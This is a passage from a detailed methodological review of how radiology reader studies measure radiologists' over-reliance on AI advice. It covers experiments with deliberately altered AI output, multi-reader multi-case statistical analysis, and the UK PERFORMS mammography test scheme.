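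### The same cases twice

Dratsch and colleagues compared how often radiologists chose the correct category when the suggestion was right and when it was wrong, using different mammograms for each, but they collected no unaided readings. The least experienced radiologists were correct 79.7% of the time with right suggestions and 19.8% with wrong ones. This gap of 60 percentage points combines the help from right suggestions, the harm from wrong ones, and any difference in difficulty between the two sets of mammograms. If these radiologists would have rated 55% of either set correctly with no suggestion, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 25 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 35. If they would have rated 70% correctly, wrong suggestions lowered it by about 50. Sánchez credits the experiment with strong internal validity because each reader saw both kinds of suggestion.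 This accounts for differences between readers, but doesn't show how accurate they would have been unaided.

The usual solution is for each reader to judge the same cases with and without AI. A washout period between the two readings is meant to let memory of the cases fade. It lasted six weeks in the British and Swedish experiments, at least a month in Milan, and 45 days on average in the aneurysm study. These gaps may not be long enough. A radiologist will forget most normal images, but a test set full of cancers and odd appearances is probably easier to remember. Readers can also remember what they learned about the test itself, such as that it contains a great many cancers, long after they have forgotten individual images.

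The order of the two readings matters for the same reason. Suppose wrong output lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points, and readers score 5 points higher on any second reading. If the unaided reading always comes first, researchers will measure a fall of only 15 points. If half the cases start with AI and half without, both conditions gain equally from the second reading, and researchers will measure the full 20-point fall. The aneurysm study balanced the order this way.

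The British, Swedish and Milan researchers all put the unaided reading first. There is a reasonable case for this order, since a reader who has already seen the AI's marks may remember them during a later "unaided" reading. But it also makes any other change between the sessions look like an effect of AI. Practice would tend to improve the second reading and hide harm, so the true harm could be larger than the measured harm. A general drift towards calling fewer cases abnormal would lower sensitivity and raise specificity even if the AI had no effect. A group of readers who read the cases unaided both times would show how much drift to expect, but none of the five experiments included one.

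### What readers are told, during and after

The Milan researchers did not tell the radiologists that they had altered any output. Full disclosure would spoil the test because readers would hunt for the false advice. A general warning that the AI can be wrong seems compatible with the test, since the students in Skitka's flight simulation had received such a warning and still followed bad recommendations. Readers in a clinic should have had one anyway.

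A test with only AI advice can't show that readers defer to machines in particular. That requires a condition in which readers believe that a colleague gave the same advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of a correct final decision when the wrong first opinion came from AI as when it came from a person. Readers may have been more sceptical of AI, or the AI errors may have been easier to spot.

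Researchers should start the debriefing with questions, such as how accurate readers thought the AI was, which Dratsch and colleagues asked, and whether they suspected any tampering. The researchers should then identify the altered outputs and give the correct answers, for safety as well as courtesy. A radiologist who believes that a real product made those errors, or that its false advice was sound, may use the product differently the next day. Using a fictitious product name reduces that risk. If colleagues in one department are taking the same test, the researchers must wait until all of them have finished before disclosing the alterations.

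### When the AI suggests the wrong category

In Dratsch and colleagues' study, 12 mammograms came with a wrong suggestion. The 11 least experienced radiologists gave the correct category on two or three of them, on average. The 11 moderately experienced radiologists did little better (24.8%, compared with 81.3% when the suggestion was right). The five most experienced got five or six right (45.5%, compared with 82.3%). The least experienced were also more likely than the other groups to follow a suggestion that was too high.

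Even without a baseline, it would be hard to explain all of these results without some influence from the suggestions. Without that influence, the 12 mammograms would have to be so difficult that inexperienced radiologists working alone could rate only a fifth of them correctly, although they rated four-fifths of the others correctly. The size of the effect is uncertain, for the reasons above. The benefit of experience is also uncertain because the most experienced group had five people, although the aneurysm study had a similar result. In that study, false alarms raised the number of follow-up MRI scans that inexperienced readers recommended from 9 to 21, while the number recommended by very experienced readers fell slightly.

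The Milan experiment found a smaller effect. Each of the six radiologists read 60 cases with altered output, half with the AI's advice visible from the start and half with the advice shown after a first decision. They followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when it was visible from the start, and revised their answer towards it in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when it came after their decision. The over-reliance rate defined earlier would count only readings in which the first answer was right. If about 86% of first answers were right, matching the radiologists' unaided accuracy on the unaltered cases, the 33.9% rate would rise to about 39%. The 36.1% rate might fall, because it may include readings in which the radiologist would have chosen the wrong category without advice.

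These figures give little support to the idea that deciding before seeing the AI's answer protects a reader. In Pesapane's experiment, the two arrangements differed by four readings out of 180. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, he calls deciding first the easiest available protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. That may be true in daily work, where a first look without AI could lead to a more careful search.

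The gap between less and more experienced radiologists was also modest. When wrong advice came first, it misled the two least experienced radiologists in 25 of 60 readings and the two most experienced in 18 of 60. Each group had only two people, so one unusually trusting or sceptical radiologist could account for the difference.

### Heatmaps

In the third phase of the Milan experiment, the radiologists also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the AI's output. They followed wrong advice in 32 of 180 readings when it came first and 31 of 180 when it came second, about half as often as before. The effect was smaller in a statistical model that adjusted for other factors. In that model, the odds of following advice that came first were 0.56 times their previous level, which would reduce a rate of 36% to about 24%, rather than the observed 18%.

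However, the heatmap phase came last. By then the radiologists had read every case twice and had seen 60 altered recommendations in the previous phase. They may have become better at these particular cases or more wary of this particular AI, and either change would reduce over-reliance even without heatmaps. The earlier phases could also explain the improvement in accuracy on unaltered cases, from 86.2% unaided to 90.1% with AI and heatmaps.

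Testing heatmaps on altered output has a further problem. If the researchers changed the recommended category but not the heatmap, the heatmap still reflected the software's original, usually better, analysis, and a radiologist could notice the mismatch. When software makes an error of its own, the heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and may offer no such clue. Dratsch and colleagues' simulated product could also display a heatmap, and their radiologists still did very badly when its suggestions were wrong. Pesapane himself warns residents that a heatmap can make a wrong output seem more convincing. The Milan result justifies repeating the comparison with real errors and a balanced order, but it is too weak to justify buying heatmaps as a safeguard.

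### Missed cancers and false alarms

Taib and colleagues' set contained 40 cancers, of which the software had missed 14. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it, or about ten cancers found without AI and five or six with it. AuntMinnie gives the p value as 0.002, the smallest that the kind of exact test the researchers used can produce from ten paired scores. If they ran the test on the readers' scores, all ten readers found fewer of these cancers with AI.

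False alarms had no such effect. The software had marked 14 cancer-free examinations, and median specificity on them rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. Even with AI, the median reader recalled eight or nine of the 14 women, so Hall's conclusion that readers handled the false alarms well, "maintaining good specificity", is too favorable. But if readers had simply adopted whatever the software indicated, they would have recalled more of these women with AI, not fewer.

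One explanation is that readers can easily check a mark by looking at the marked region, but have to search the whole breast to find something the software missed. Another is that readers became more reluctant to recall anyone in the second session, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity together. Results on correctly rated normal examinations would help distinguish these explanations, but the set contained only six.

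The eye-tracking data are consistent with the first explanation but do not prove it. On cancers that the software had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without. On false alarms, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports them for the false alarms, as does their comment, quoted by Hall, about "a quicker, more superficial review of FP [false-positive] prompts". All these changes are small, and a 6% drop in the rate of fixations does not obviously explain why the number of cancers found fell by nearly half.

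A narrower search is not always harmful. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the gaze of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms, half with cancer. With AI, their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and they spent longer on the region that contained the cancer. Their AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Whether searching less because of AI helps or harms a reader depends on whether the AI points to the right place, so gaze data are hard to interpret without knowing which cases the AI got wrong.

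### A shift towards the software's operating point

The Swedish experiment shows how a test set can itself change the readers. When the 758 women originally attended screening, radiologists had recalled 61% of those with cancer, at a specificity of 98%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had other radiologists read the same images as a list that was half cancers, with two readers per case and a consensus discussion. The results without AI were very different, and adding AI changed them again:

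| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Experiment without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Experiment with AI | 75% | 86% |
| Software alone | 69% | 96% |

Nobody had told the radiologists how many cancers the list contained. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that they gradually noticed how many there were and unintentionally began to call more cases abnormal. The comparison isn't exact, because the original radiologists were different people and could see earlier images and reported symptoms, but those differences alone can't easily explain a fall in specificity from 98% to 67%.

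With AI, the radiologists moved about halfway towards the software's sensitivity and about two-thirds of the way towards its specificity. They missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed, for a net loss of 23. They also made 71 fewer false recalls. In the individual readings, radiologists changed from abnormal to normal 168 times and from normal to abnormal six times, whereas ordinary inconsistency would produce a more even split. They mostly dropped findings they had rated only mildly suspicious, and 57 of the 168 changes to normal were for women who had cancer.

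The six-point drop in sensitivity does not show that AI would lower sensitivity by that much in real screening. At a specificity of 67%, a programme that screened 10,000 women, 60 of them with cancer, would falsely recall about 3,250, compared with about 160 at the specificity of the original screening. No screening programme operates at 67% specificity. The software's threshold came from ordinary screening, and using it moved the radiologists back towards ordinary behaviour, though they still found more of the cancers than the original radiologists had. Readers in a real programme already work near the software's operating point, so there would be much less room for such a shift.

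This is also a reason to be careful with the word "over-reliance". Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish an increase in errors of every kind from a move towards the software's operating point, which trades one kind of error for another and may be desirable.

### Why the size of the effect does not carry over

In Taib and colleagues' test set, cancer was more common among the examinations the software rated negative (14 of 20, or 70%) than among those it rated positive (26 of 40, or 65%), so a reader would have done best to ignore the software. If software in a screening programme marked 1,000 of 10,000 examinations and missed six cancers, only one in 1,500 of the unmarked examinations would be a cancer. Readers who pay less attention to unmarked images are responding sensibly to those odds, but they score worse on the test as a result. It is still useful to know that readers do this, because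 the cancers among unmarked images are the ones for which a human reader is most needed. But the test can't measure how many patients are affected.

Estimating that number also requires knowing how often the software misses a cancer. In the earlier example of 10,000 screening examinations, an unaided reader finds 48 of the 60 cancers. If the software leaves six of the 60 unmarked, and readers find 71% of those six without AI and 39% with it, they find about two fewer with AI. If AI also raises sensitivity on the other 54 from 81% to 85%, readers find about two more of those, and the total stays at 48. If the software leaves 12 unmarked, the loss is about four and the gain is still about two. The same result on AI-missed cancers is therefore compatible with no net harm, with some net harm or, if the gain on marked cancers is larger, with a net benefit. Sánchez reports that sensitivity in the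 MASAI trial was higher with AI-supported reading, at 80.5%, but this does not rule out a serious loss on the cancers that the software missed.

The drop from 71% to 39% may not hold in a clinic either. It could be smaller because clinical readers usually have earlier images to compare, often a second reader, and a patient who will suffer if they are wrong. It could be larger because they also have months of experience with software that is nearly always right, which an experiment with an error in every second or third case cannot reproduce. Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna whom Hall quotes, thinks that even experienced radiologists who are used to software performing well might overlook a change in its performance after an update.

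Small numbers of readers add to the uncertainty. Three, six or ten people can't represent a profession, however many cases they read, and an estimate has to allow for variation among readers as well as cases. The Milan experiment's 180 readings came from six people at one centre. Treating those readings as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 43% for its 36% figure, which is too narrow for radiologists in general.

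A test with known errors is more useful for comparing arrangements under the same conditions. A department could test whether its readers catch more of the AI's misses when the software shows fewer weak marks, or when they must record a first opinion. The artificial error rate would affect both arms equally, and if the order were balanced, the department could see which arrangement misled its readers less. It would still need to confirm the difference in routine work before counting on a benefit to patients.

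## Comparing accuracy with and without AI across readers and cases

The usual way to compare accuracy with and without AI is a multi-reader multi-case study, in which several readers each judge the same cases under both conditions. The results should hold for other readers and other patients, so the analysis has to allow for chance in the choice of both, which ordinary statistical tests don't do.

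The eye-tracking study mentioned earlier, by Gommers and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center, shows how much the p value can depend on the choice of test. Its 12 radiologists, from ten institutions, each read 75 mammograms with cancer both with and without AI, for 900 readings in each condition. They caught the cancer in 735 readings without AI (81.7%) and 785 with it (87.2%). A standard test for two percentages, which treats all 1,800 readings as independent, gives a p value of about 0.001, while the researchers' multi-reader analysis of the same counts gave 0.06.

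### Where the variation comes from

The standard test is invalid here because it treats the 900 readings as independent, when they come from 12 radiologists reading the same 75 cancers. Most of the radiologists will miss a very faint cancer, so the twelfth miss adds little information to the first few. Readings by one radiologist also resemble each other, since someone who responds well to AI will tend to do so on many cases.

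A common way to describe this is to write each suspicion score as a sum:

Score = average + AI effect + reader + case + reader × AI + case × AI + reader × case + residual

The reader part of a score is high for someone who gives high scores to everything, and the case part is high for an obvious cancer. The reader × AI part covers how AI affects readers differently, and the case × AI part covers cases on which AI helps or hurts every reader. The residual includes ordinary inconsistency. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* (Hillis, 2023) describes the model of this kind that researchers most often use to simulate reader studies, which dates from 1997.

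When the same people read the same cases both ways, the reader, case and reader × case parts are equal in the two conditions and cancel out of the difference. This is the great advantage of the design. For J readers and K cases, what remains is:

Variance of the average difference = V_R/J + V_C/K + V_E/(J × K)

V_R is the variance between readers in how much AI changes their results, V_C is the corresponding variance between cases, and V_E is the residual variance. Only the V_E term shrinks in proportion to the total number of readings, but the standard test assumes all of the variance does.

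### A worked example

Suppose five invented readers judge 50 cancers with and without AI.

| Reader | Found only with AI | Found only without AI | Change in sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 9 | 1 | +16 points |
| B | 7 | 1 | +12 points |
| C | 6 | 2 | +8 points |
| D | 4 | 2 | +4 points |
| E | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The average gain is 8 percentage points. To find its standard error, give each reader a 1 for a cancer found only with AI, −1 for one found only without it, and 0 otherwise. Adding up the five readers' values for each cancer shows that the changes are concentrated in a few cases. The total is 4 for three cancers, 3 for two, 2 for three, 1 for five, −1 for two, −2 for two, −3 for one, and 0 for the other 32. The calculation then has four steps:

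1. Measure the spread between readers. Square each reader's distance from the average gain (0.08, 0.04, 0, −0.04 and −0.08), add up the squares, multiply by 50 cancers and divide by 4, one less than the number of readers. This gives 0.200.
2. Measure the spread between cancers in the same way, multiplying by 5 readers and dividing by 49. This gives 0.384.
3. Take the variation that neither readers nor cancers explain, and divide it by 4 × 49. This gives 0.086.
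4. Add the first two results, subtract the third (because both of them include it), and divide by the 250 pairs of readings. The variance is 0.00199, and its square root, the standard error, is 4.5 percentage points.

With the correct standard error, the p-value for the gain is about 0.09 and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 17. Treating the 250 pairs as independent would understate the standard error at 2.4 points and make the gain look highly significant.

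The same figures give estimates of the three variances (0.0023 for V_R, 0.060 for V_C and 0.086 for V_E), which can then predict the standard error of a larger study:

| | 50 cancers | 200 cancers | 1,000 cancers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 readers | 4.5 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 10 readers | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 20 readers | 3.7 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

Adding cancer cases reduces the standard error a lot at first, but with five readers it cannot fall below 2.1 points, because V_R/J doesn't depend on the number of cases. Ten readers with 200 cancer cases give almost the same precision as five readers with 1,000, and require less than half as many readings.

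### Three methods of analysis

Sensitivity is easy to analyse this way because each reader either finds or misses each cancer. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is harder to analyse because it comes from comparing cases, so no single case has an AUC. Researchers mostly use three methods to analyse it.

The Obuchowski-Rockette method works with one AUC per reader and condition. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, set out its current form:

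1. Calculate each reader's AUC with and without AI.
2. Calculate two mean squares from these AUCs, one for the difference between conditions, MS(AI), and one for how far readers differ in that difference, MS(reader × AI).
3. Estimate how strongly chance errors in the AUCs go together because the readers share cases. Cov2 is the covariance between two readers in the same condition, and Cov3 is the covariance between two readers in different conditions. Analysts estimate both by resampling the cases or from a formula.
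4. Calculate F = MS(AI) ÷ [MS(reader × AI) + J × (Cov2 − Cov3)], counting a negative Cov2 − Cov3 as zero.
5. Compare F with its reference distribution, whose degrees of freedom depend on the same quantities.

The standard error of the difference in AUC is the square root of 2/J times the bracket in step 4. Without the covariance term, the test would be an ordinary paired t test on the readers' AUCs. The covariance term accounts for the chance that AI is more helpful on the sampled cases than on cases in general, which would raise all the readers' AUCs with AI together.

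The Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method instead gives each case its own "pseudovalue". It calculates a reader's AUC from all K cases, then recalculates it with one case left out. The pseudovalue of that case is K times the full AUC minus (K − 1) times the AUC without it. If a reader has an AUC of 0.930 on 150 cases, and 0.932 without one particular case, the pseudovalue is 150 × 0.930 − 149 × 0.932, or about 0.63, well below 0.930 because the reader ranked that case badly. Analysts then treat the pseudovalues as ordinary scores and separate the reader, case and residual variation as in the worked example. For sensitivity, a pseudovalue is 1 for a cancer found and 0 for one missed, so the example was already an analysis of this type. Hillis and Schartz note that the two methods are equivalent when every reader reads every case in both conditions, if both methods estimate the AUC in the same way and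 the first method uses leave-one-out resampling for its covariances.

Gallas's method uses U-statistics, which are averages over all possible groups of observations. The AUC is a U-statistic because it averages a score over all pairs of one diseased and one disease-free case, where a correct ranking scores 1 and a tie scores one half. The method multiplies the scores of two pairs at a time and averages the products separately according to whether the pairs share a reader, a diseased case, a disease-free case, or some combination of these. It then calculates the variance from these averages, without assuming that reader effects are normally distributed. Gallas's *Package 'iMRMC'* states that the software can also handle missing readings and designs in which readers see different cases. FDA's *iMRMC* page warns that the method may produce a negative variance with small datasets. This means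 that the study has too little data for the method, not that the estimate is very precise.

### What random and fixed readers let one conclude

Before running any of these analyses, researchers must decide whether to treat readers as random, meaning a sample from a larger population, or as fixed, meaning the only readers of interest. A company claiming that its product helps radiologists in general needs to treat readers as random. A department that wants to know whether AI helps its own six radiologists can treat them as fixed, but its conclusion will then apply only to those six reading future cases, not to radiologists who join later.

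The choice has a large effect on how many cases a study needs. In Hillis and Schartz's example, five radiologists looked for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, on two kinds of MRI. To have an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05, a similar study with five readers would need 213 cases if the readers were treated as random and 126 if they were treated as fixed. With three random readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough. This is partly because of the V_R/J term and partly because three readers give a very poor estimate of how much readers vary, so even with thousands of cases the observed difference would have to exceed about 4.3 standard errors, instead of the usual two or so.

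Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for any claim about readers in general. Many studies are close to that minimum. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 multi-reader studies of AI on chest X-rays, CT and MRI, which had a median of 5.5 readers and about 160 cases.

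A 2026 crossover study from the Technical University of Munich had far more cases but only five readers. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* reports that the radiologists read chest X-rays from 1,200 consecutive patients five times, once without AI and once with each of four commercial products. The readings were 14 days apart. No product consistently improved accuracy. For fluid around the lungs and for lung nodules, several combinations of radiologist and product were less accurate than the radiologist alone because of extra false positives. Three of the five radiologists read faster with AI, by 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four reported feeling more confident.

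The study used consecutive patients, which makes it more realistic than one using a set that is half cancers. But all five radiologists had between one and six years of experience, so it provides little evidence about senior ones. Five readers, four products and five types of finding also make 100 comparisons, of which about five would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone, unless the researchers corrected for this. The false positives are also uncertain because the reference standard was the final clinical report, with CT where available. If that report omitted a real nodule, anyone who found it with AI would be counted as raising a false alarm. The study is good evidence that greater speed and confidence don't imply greater accuracy, but weaker evidence that the products caused harm.

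### What a gain in average AUC can hide

In the Radboud study, mean AUC rose significantly (p < 0.001), but neither sensitivity nor specificity changed significantly. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, a 2026 study, also reported a modest gain in AUC and no significant change in diagnostic accuracy. This may be because AUC uses the whole range of suspicion scores and so detects smaller effects. But readers can also raise their AUC by moving their scores towards the AI's without changing any decision. A radiologist who would have scored a cancer 60 and recalled the woman might score it 80 after seeing the AI's 90, and still recall her.

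AUC has an advantage in test sets with many cancers because it depends less on the share of cancers than sensitivity and specificity do. Gallas, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*, compared film and digital mammography in five reader studies, three of which used a screening-like mix of cases. As the share of cancers in those three rose from 11% to 46%, sensitivity with digital images rose from 68% to 75% and specificity fell from 61% to 53%, but AUC barely changed. They also asked readers for a yes/no recall decision before the numerical score, a procedure worth copying because it gives sensitivity and specificity as well as AUC from one reading.

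AUC is an average over cases, and the AI is usually wrong on only a small share of them. Suppose the AI misses ten of the 75 cancers in a set. Without AI, readers have an AUC of 0.95 on the 65 cancers the AI marks and 0.80 on the ten it misses, with both groups compared against the same normal cases. The overall AUC is (65 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.80)/75, or 0.93. With AI, the two AUCs become 0.99 and 0.70, and the overall AUC rises to 0.95. The study's main result is then an improvement, even though the readers do much worse on the cancers the AI misses.

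Real data show a similar imbalance. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 radiologists who gave probabilities for 15 findings on chest X-rays. Error was the distance from an expert panel's probability, on a scale of 0 to 100. AI assistance reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average when the AI's own error was below 20, but increased it by 16.8 points when the AI's error was above 80. The first group had 176,130 assessments and the second had 371, so combining them would lower the average benefit by only 0.04 points.

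RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) quotes Gommers as saying that low AI scores probably reassured the radiologists in her study. She considers the risk from AI errors relatively low because AI reads mammograms about as well as radiologists do. That is a reasonable argument about how often the AI is wrong, but a reader study with few AI errors can't show how those errors affect readers.

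### Planning the analysis of AI-wrong cases

A study of over-reliance must be designed to include enough cases that the AI gets wrong. In a typical study from Zhao and colleagues' review, about half of the 160 cases were cancers. If the AI missed 15% of those cancers, readers would see only about 12 cases with a missed cancer.

The variance formula gives a rough estimate of how many cases are enough. Suppose ten readers will judge cancers that the AI missed. The effect of AI varies between readers with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (V_R = 0.01), and a pilot study suggests 0.06 for V_C and 0.20 for V_E. An 80% chance of detecting a loss requires a standard error of about the loss divided by 2.8. Detecting a 20-point loss in sensitivity therefore takes about 20 missed cancers. Detecting a 10-point loss takes about 290 with ten readers, or 90 with twenty. This shortcut somewhat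 underestimates the requirements when there are few readers.

Before anyone reads a case, researchers should write down the score at which the AI's output counts as positive, the outcomes (sensitivity on cancers the AI missed and, separately, specificity on its false alarms), and the largest loss they would accept. They need this limit because a non-significant result in a small group of cases is not evidence of safety. To claim that AI does no serious harm on the cancers it misses, they need a confidence interval that excludes a loss larger than the limit, such as 10 percentage points. The experiments with deliberately wrong output are one way to get enough of these cases.

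Researchers should use the AI's output and the reference standard to choose the cases in the group, not the readers' results. If they select cases that readers got right without AI, they will find some new errors when those readers use AI, even if the AI had no influence, because readers don't always give the same answer when they read a case twice.

### Who benefits, and the false link with low skill

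The effect of AI also varies between readers, which the average doesn't show. In the analysis by Yu and colleagues, the effect on a radiologist's error over all findings ranged from an improvement of 1.4 points to a worsening of 1.3. Some of that range is noise, since each radiologist read only 60 cases, so the researchers pulled the individual estimates towards the overall average, a correction called shrinkage. After this, the half of the radiologists who benefited most still improved by 0.47 points on average, and the other half got worse by 0.36. Years of experience, a specialty in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit. Most of the AI output here was close to right, so this result is compatible with the signs that experience protects readers from wrong output.

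A careless analysis will nearly always find that weaker readers gain most from AI. That result is plausible, but regression to the mean can produce it even when AI has no effect. Suppose 100 readers are all exactly 85% accurate, and each reads 50 cases without AI and 50 equally difficult ones with it. If the AI has no effect, the 25 readers with the lowest unaided scores will average about 79% without it, by luck alone, and 85% with it, because their bad luck doesn't carry over. They will seem to have gained 6 points, and the 25 highest scorers will seem to have lost 6.

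Yu and colleagues showed the effect in their own data. When they used the same unaided readings to measure both skill and benefit, each extra point of unaided error was associated with about 0.3 points more improvement, a highly significant link. The link was no longer significant when they measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed a larger part of the same dataset, with 227 radiologists and 324 patient cases. He counted an assessment as correct if it fell on the same side of 50% as the expert panel's. Mean accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. To avoid the false link between unaided skill and benefit from AI, he compared the benefit on each case with the radiologist's unaided skill on the other cases. Radiologists whose unaided accuracy was one standard deviation higher gained 0.34 percentage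 points less from AI, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

The link became stronger when Martin also accounted for calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched their accuracy. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those one standard deviation more accurate gained 0.69 points less (p = 0.005). Better-calibrated radiologists gained 0.49 points more than others with the same accuracy (p = 0.026). A plausible explanation is that weaker readers have more errors to fix, but also tend to be overconfident and so reject advice they need.

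The calibration result is fragile, though. Calibration on its own had no association with benefit (p = 0.96), and Martin had not registered the analysis in advance. The experiment also combined three designs. The calibration effect was small and not significant in the design where 33 radiologists read every case both with and without AI in varied order. It was largest in the design where readers always got the AI on a second look at the same cases, which makes the AI's effect hard to separate from the benefit of looking twice. Leaving out one case at a time also can't remove luck that affects a whole session, such as a reader being tired that day.

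The same problem arises when a department gives AI or extra training to the readers who did worst on a test. Their next scores will probably improve whatever the department does. To find out whether the AI helped, the department should choose those readers using one set of cases, then test them with and without AI on another.

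## Scheduled test sets

A programme can check whether all its readers remain competent by testing them at regular intervals on cases with known answers, whereas a multi-reader study measures a few volunteers once. All the programme's readers read the same cases and know they are being tested, and the organisers follow up anyone who scores far below their colleagues. The UK's breast screening programme has done this since 1991 with a scheme called PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening). PERFORMS tests reading without AI, but a programme could use the same format to test reading with it.

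### How PERFORMS works

Each PERFORMS set contains mammograms from 60 women. Screening centres contribute the images, and the organisers work with a panel of ten experienced breast radiologists to choose difficult ones. Biopsy confirms the cancers, and a normal case is included only if the woman's next mammogram, three years later, is also normal. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) analysed ten sets in which 318 of 1,200 breasts had cancer, or about 32 per set. Roughly half the women in a set therefore have cancer, whereas readers in the screening programme find about eight cancers per 1,000 women.

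Readers view the images on their usual workstation, rate each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (malignant), and mark anything suspicious. A rating of 3 or more means recall. As soon as they finish the set, they see the pathology result and the panel's opinion for each case. After everyone has finished, they also receive a comparison with their peers.

Under the scheme, a reader is an outlier if their score for either cancer detection or AUC is more than 1.5 times the interquartile range below the 25th percentile. *Breast imaging readers’ performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme* (Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 110 readers from six countries on a shorter set, with 18 cancerous breasts. The middle half of the readers detected between 61.1% and 88.9% of the cancers, a range of 27.8 points. The cut-off for cancer detection was therefore 61.1 − 1.5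 × 27.8, or 19.4%, and three readers fell below it.

The cut-off was very lenient, since a reader who found only four of the 18 cancers would have passed. It was low because the readers varied so much, and a more uniform group would have produced a stricter one. A single department usually has too few readers to calculate its own cut-off. *A potential method to identify poor breast screening performance* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2012) found that about 25 readers were enough for an approximate cut-off, so a national scheme can identify outliers soon after they take the test.

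The organisers notify outliers and the regional quality assurance office, and offer support and training. English guidance on image reading, *Breast screening* (2024), also tells readers to compare their results in external schemes with their real screening results every year. According to the guidance, a few readers are likely to need retraining, for example on secondment to an accredited centre.

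### How well test scores predict clinical work

In the largest comparison, researchers matched the PERFORMS scores of 452 readers in England with three years of their screening results. The correlation was 0.18 for cancer detection rate, 0.15 for recall rate and 0.26 for positive predictive value, the share of recalled women who had cancer. All three were statistically significant, but a correlation of 0.18 means test scores account for only about 3% of the variation in cancer detection rates.

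Readers who had been outliers on at least one set did worse in practice. They found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.9 for the other readers, and 14% of their recalls were cancers, compared with 17%. The two groups had similar recall rates. Their detection rates overlapped a great deal: if the rates were normally distributed, a randomly chosen outlier would have a lower rate than a randomly chosen non-outlier only about 63% of the time. Outlier status is therefore a good reason to review a reader's work, but not enough to conclude that the work is poor.

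*Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance in Clinical Practice* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) compared 83 American radiologists' clinical results with their scores on five test sets of about 110 mammograms each. Three sets had 15 cancers and two had 30. On the two 15-cancer sets with many subtle cancers, the correlation was 0.46 for sensitivity and 0.24 for specificity when an expert panel's judgement of which women needed recall was used as the standard. On the 30-cancer sets, the correlations were close to zero.

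It makes sense that hard cases would work better, because cancers that everyone finds can't separate good readers from poor ones. The apparent advantage of having fewer cancers is less certain. The near-zero result for sensitivity combines two sets with correlations of 0.38 and −0.51 for the cancer cases, from only 11 and 15 radiologists. Radiologists who do better on a test are unlikely to do worse in the clinic, so at least the second figure is probably due in large part to chance. PERFORMS sets also contain a high proportion of cancers, yet their scores were somewhat related to clinical results.

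### Noise in the clinical results

Low correlations may reflect imprecise clinical results rather than a bad test. A reader in the English study who met the minimum of 4,500 first readings in three years would have found about 35 cancers. Among equally skilled readers with that workload, chance alone would give detection rates a standard deviation of about 1.3 per 1,000. The actual standard deviation across all 452 readers was 1.55 per 1,000.

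Random error in either measure lowers the correlation between them. Correcting for chance in the clinical rates would raise the correlation from 0.18 to about 0.34 if every reader had read only the minimum number of cases, but only to 0.22 if they had all read twice as many. Differences between the women screened in different places also add noise, as do chance errors on the test itself.

The American results were noisier still, because clinical sensitivity was estimated from an average of only 26 cancers per radiologist. Even if each radiologist's true sensitivity relative to colleagues were the same in both settings, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points between radiologists, the expected correlation would be only about 0.3 with 26 clinical cancers and 15 test cancers. It would rise to about 0.4 with 30 test cancers, so this kind of noise can't explain why the sets with more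 cancers did worse.

The test has more cancers and more certain answers, while the clinical figures reflect how people actually work, so a programme shouldn't treat the clinical figures as the truth and the test as a poor approximation of it. Miglioretti and colleagues note that no study has shown whether correlations of this size are high enough to identify the radiologists who would benefit from training.

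### Knowing that it is a test

Readers may also behave differently because they know they are being tested, which researchers call the laboratory effect. A false recall in a test harms nobody, so readers may recall more freely. They may concentrate harder because an assessor will see their results, or less hard because no patient depends on them. A high share of cancers in the test set can lead them to recall more, as it apparently did in the Swedish experiment. In daily work, readers may miss more cancers because cancer is rare.

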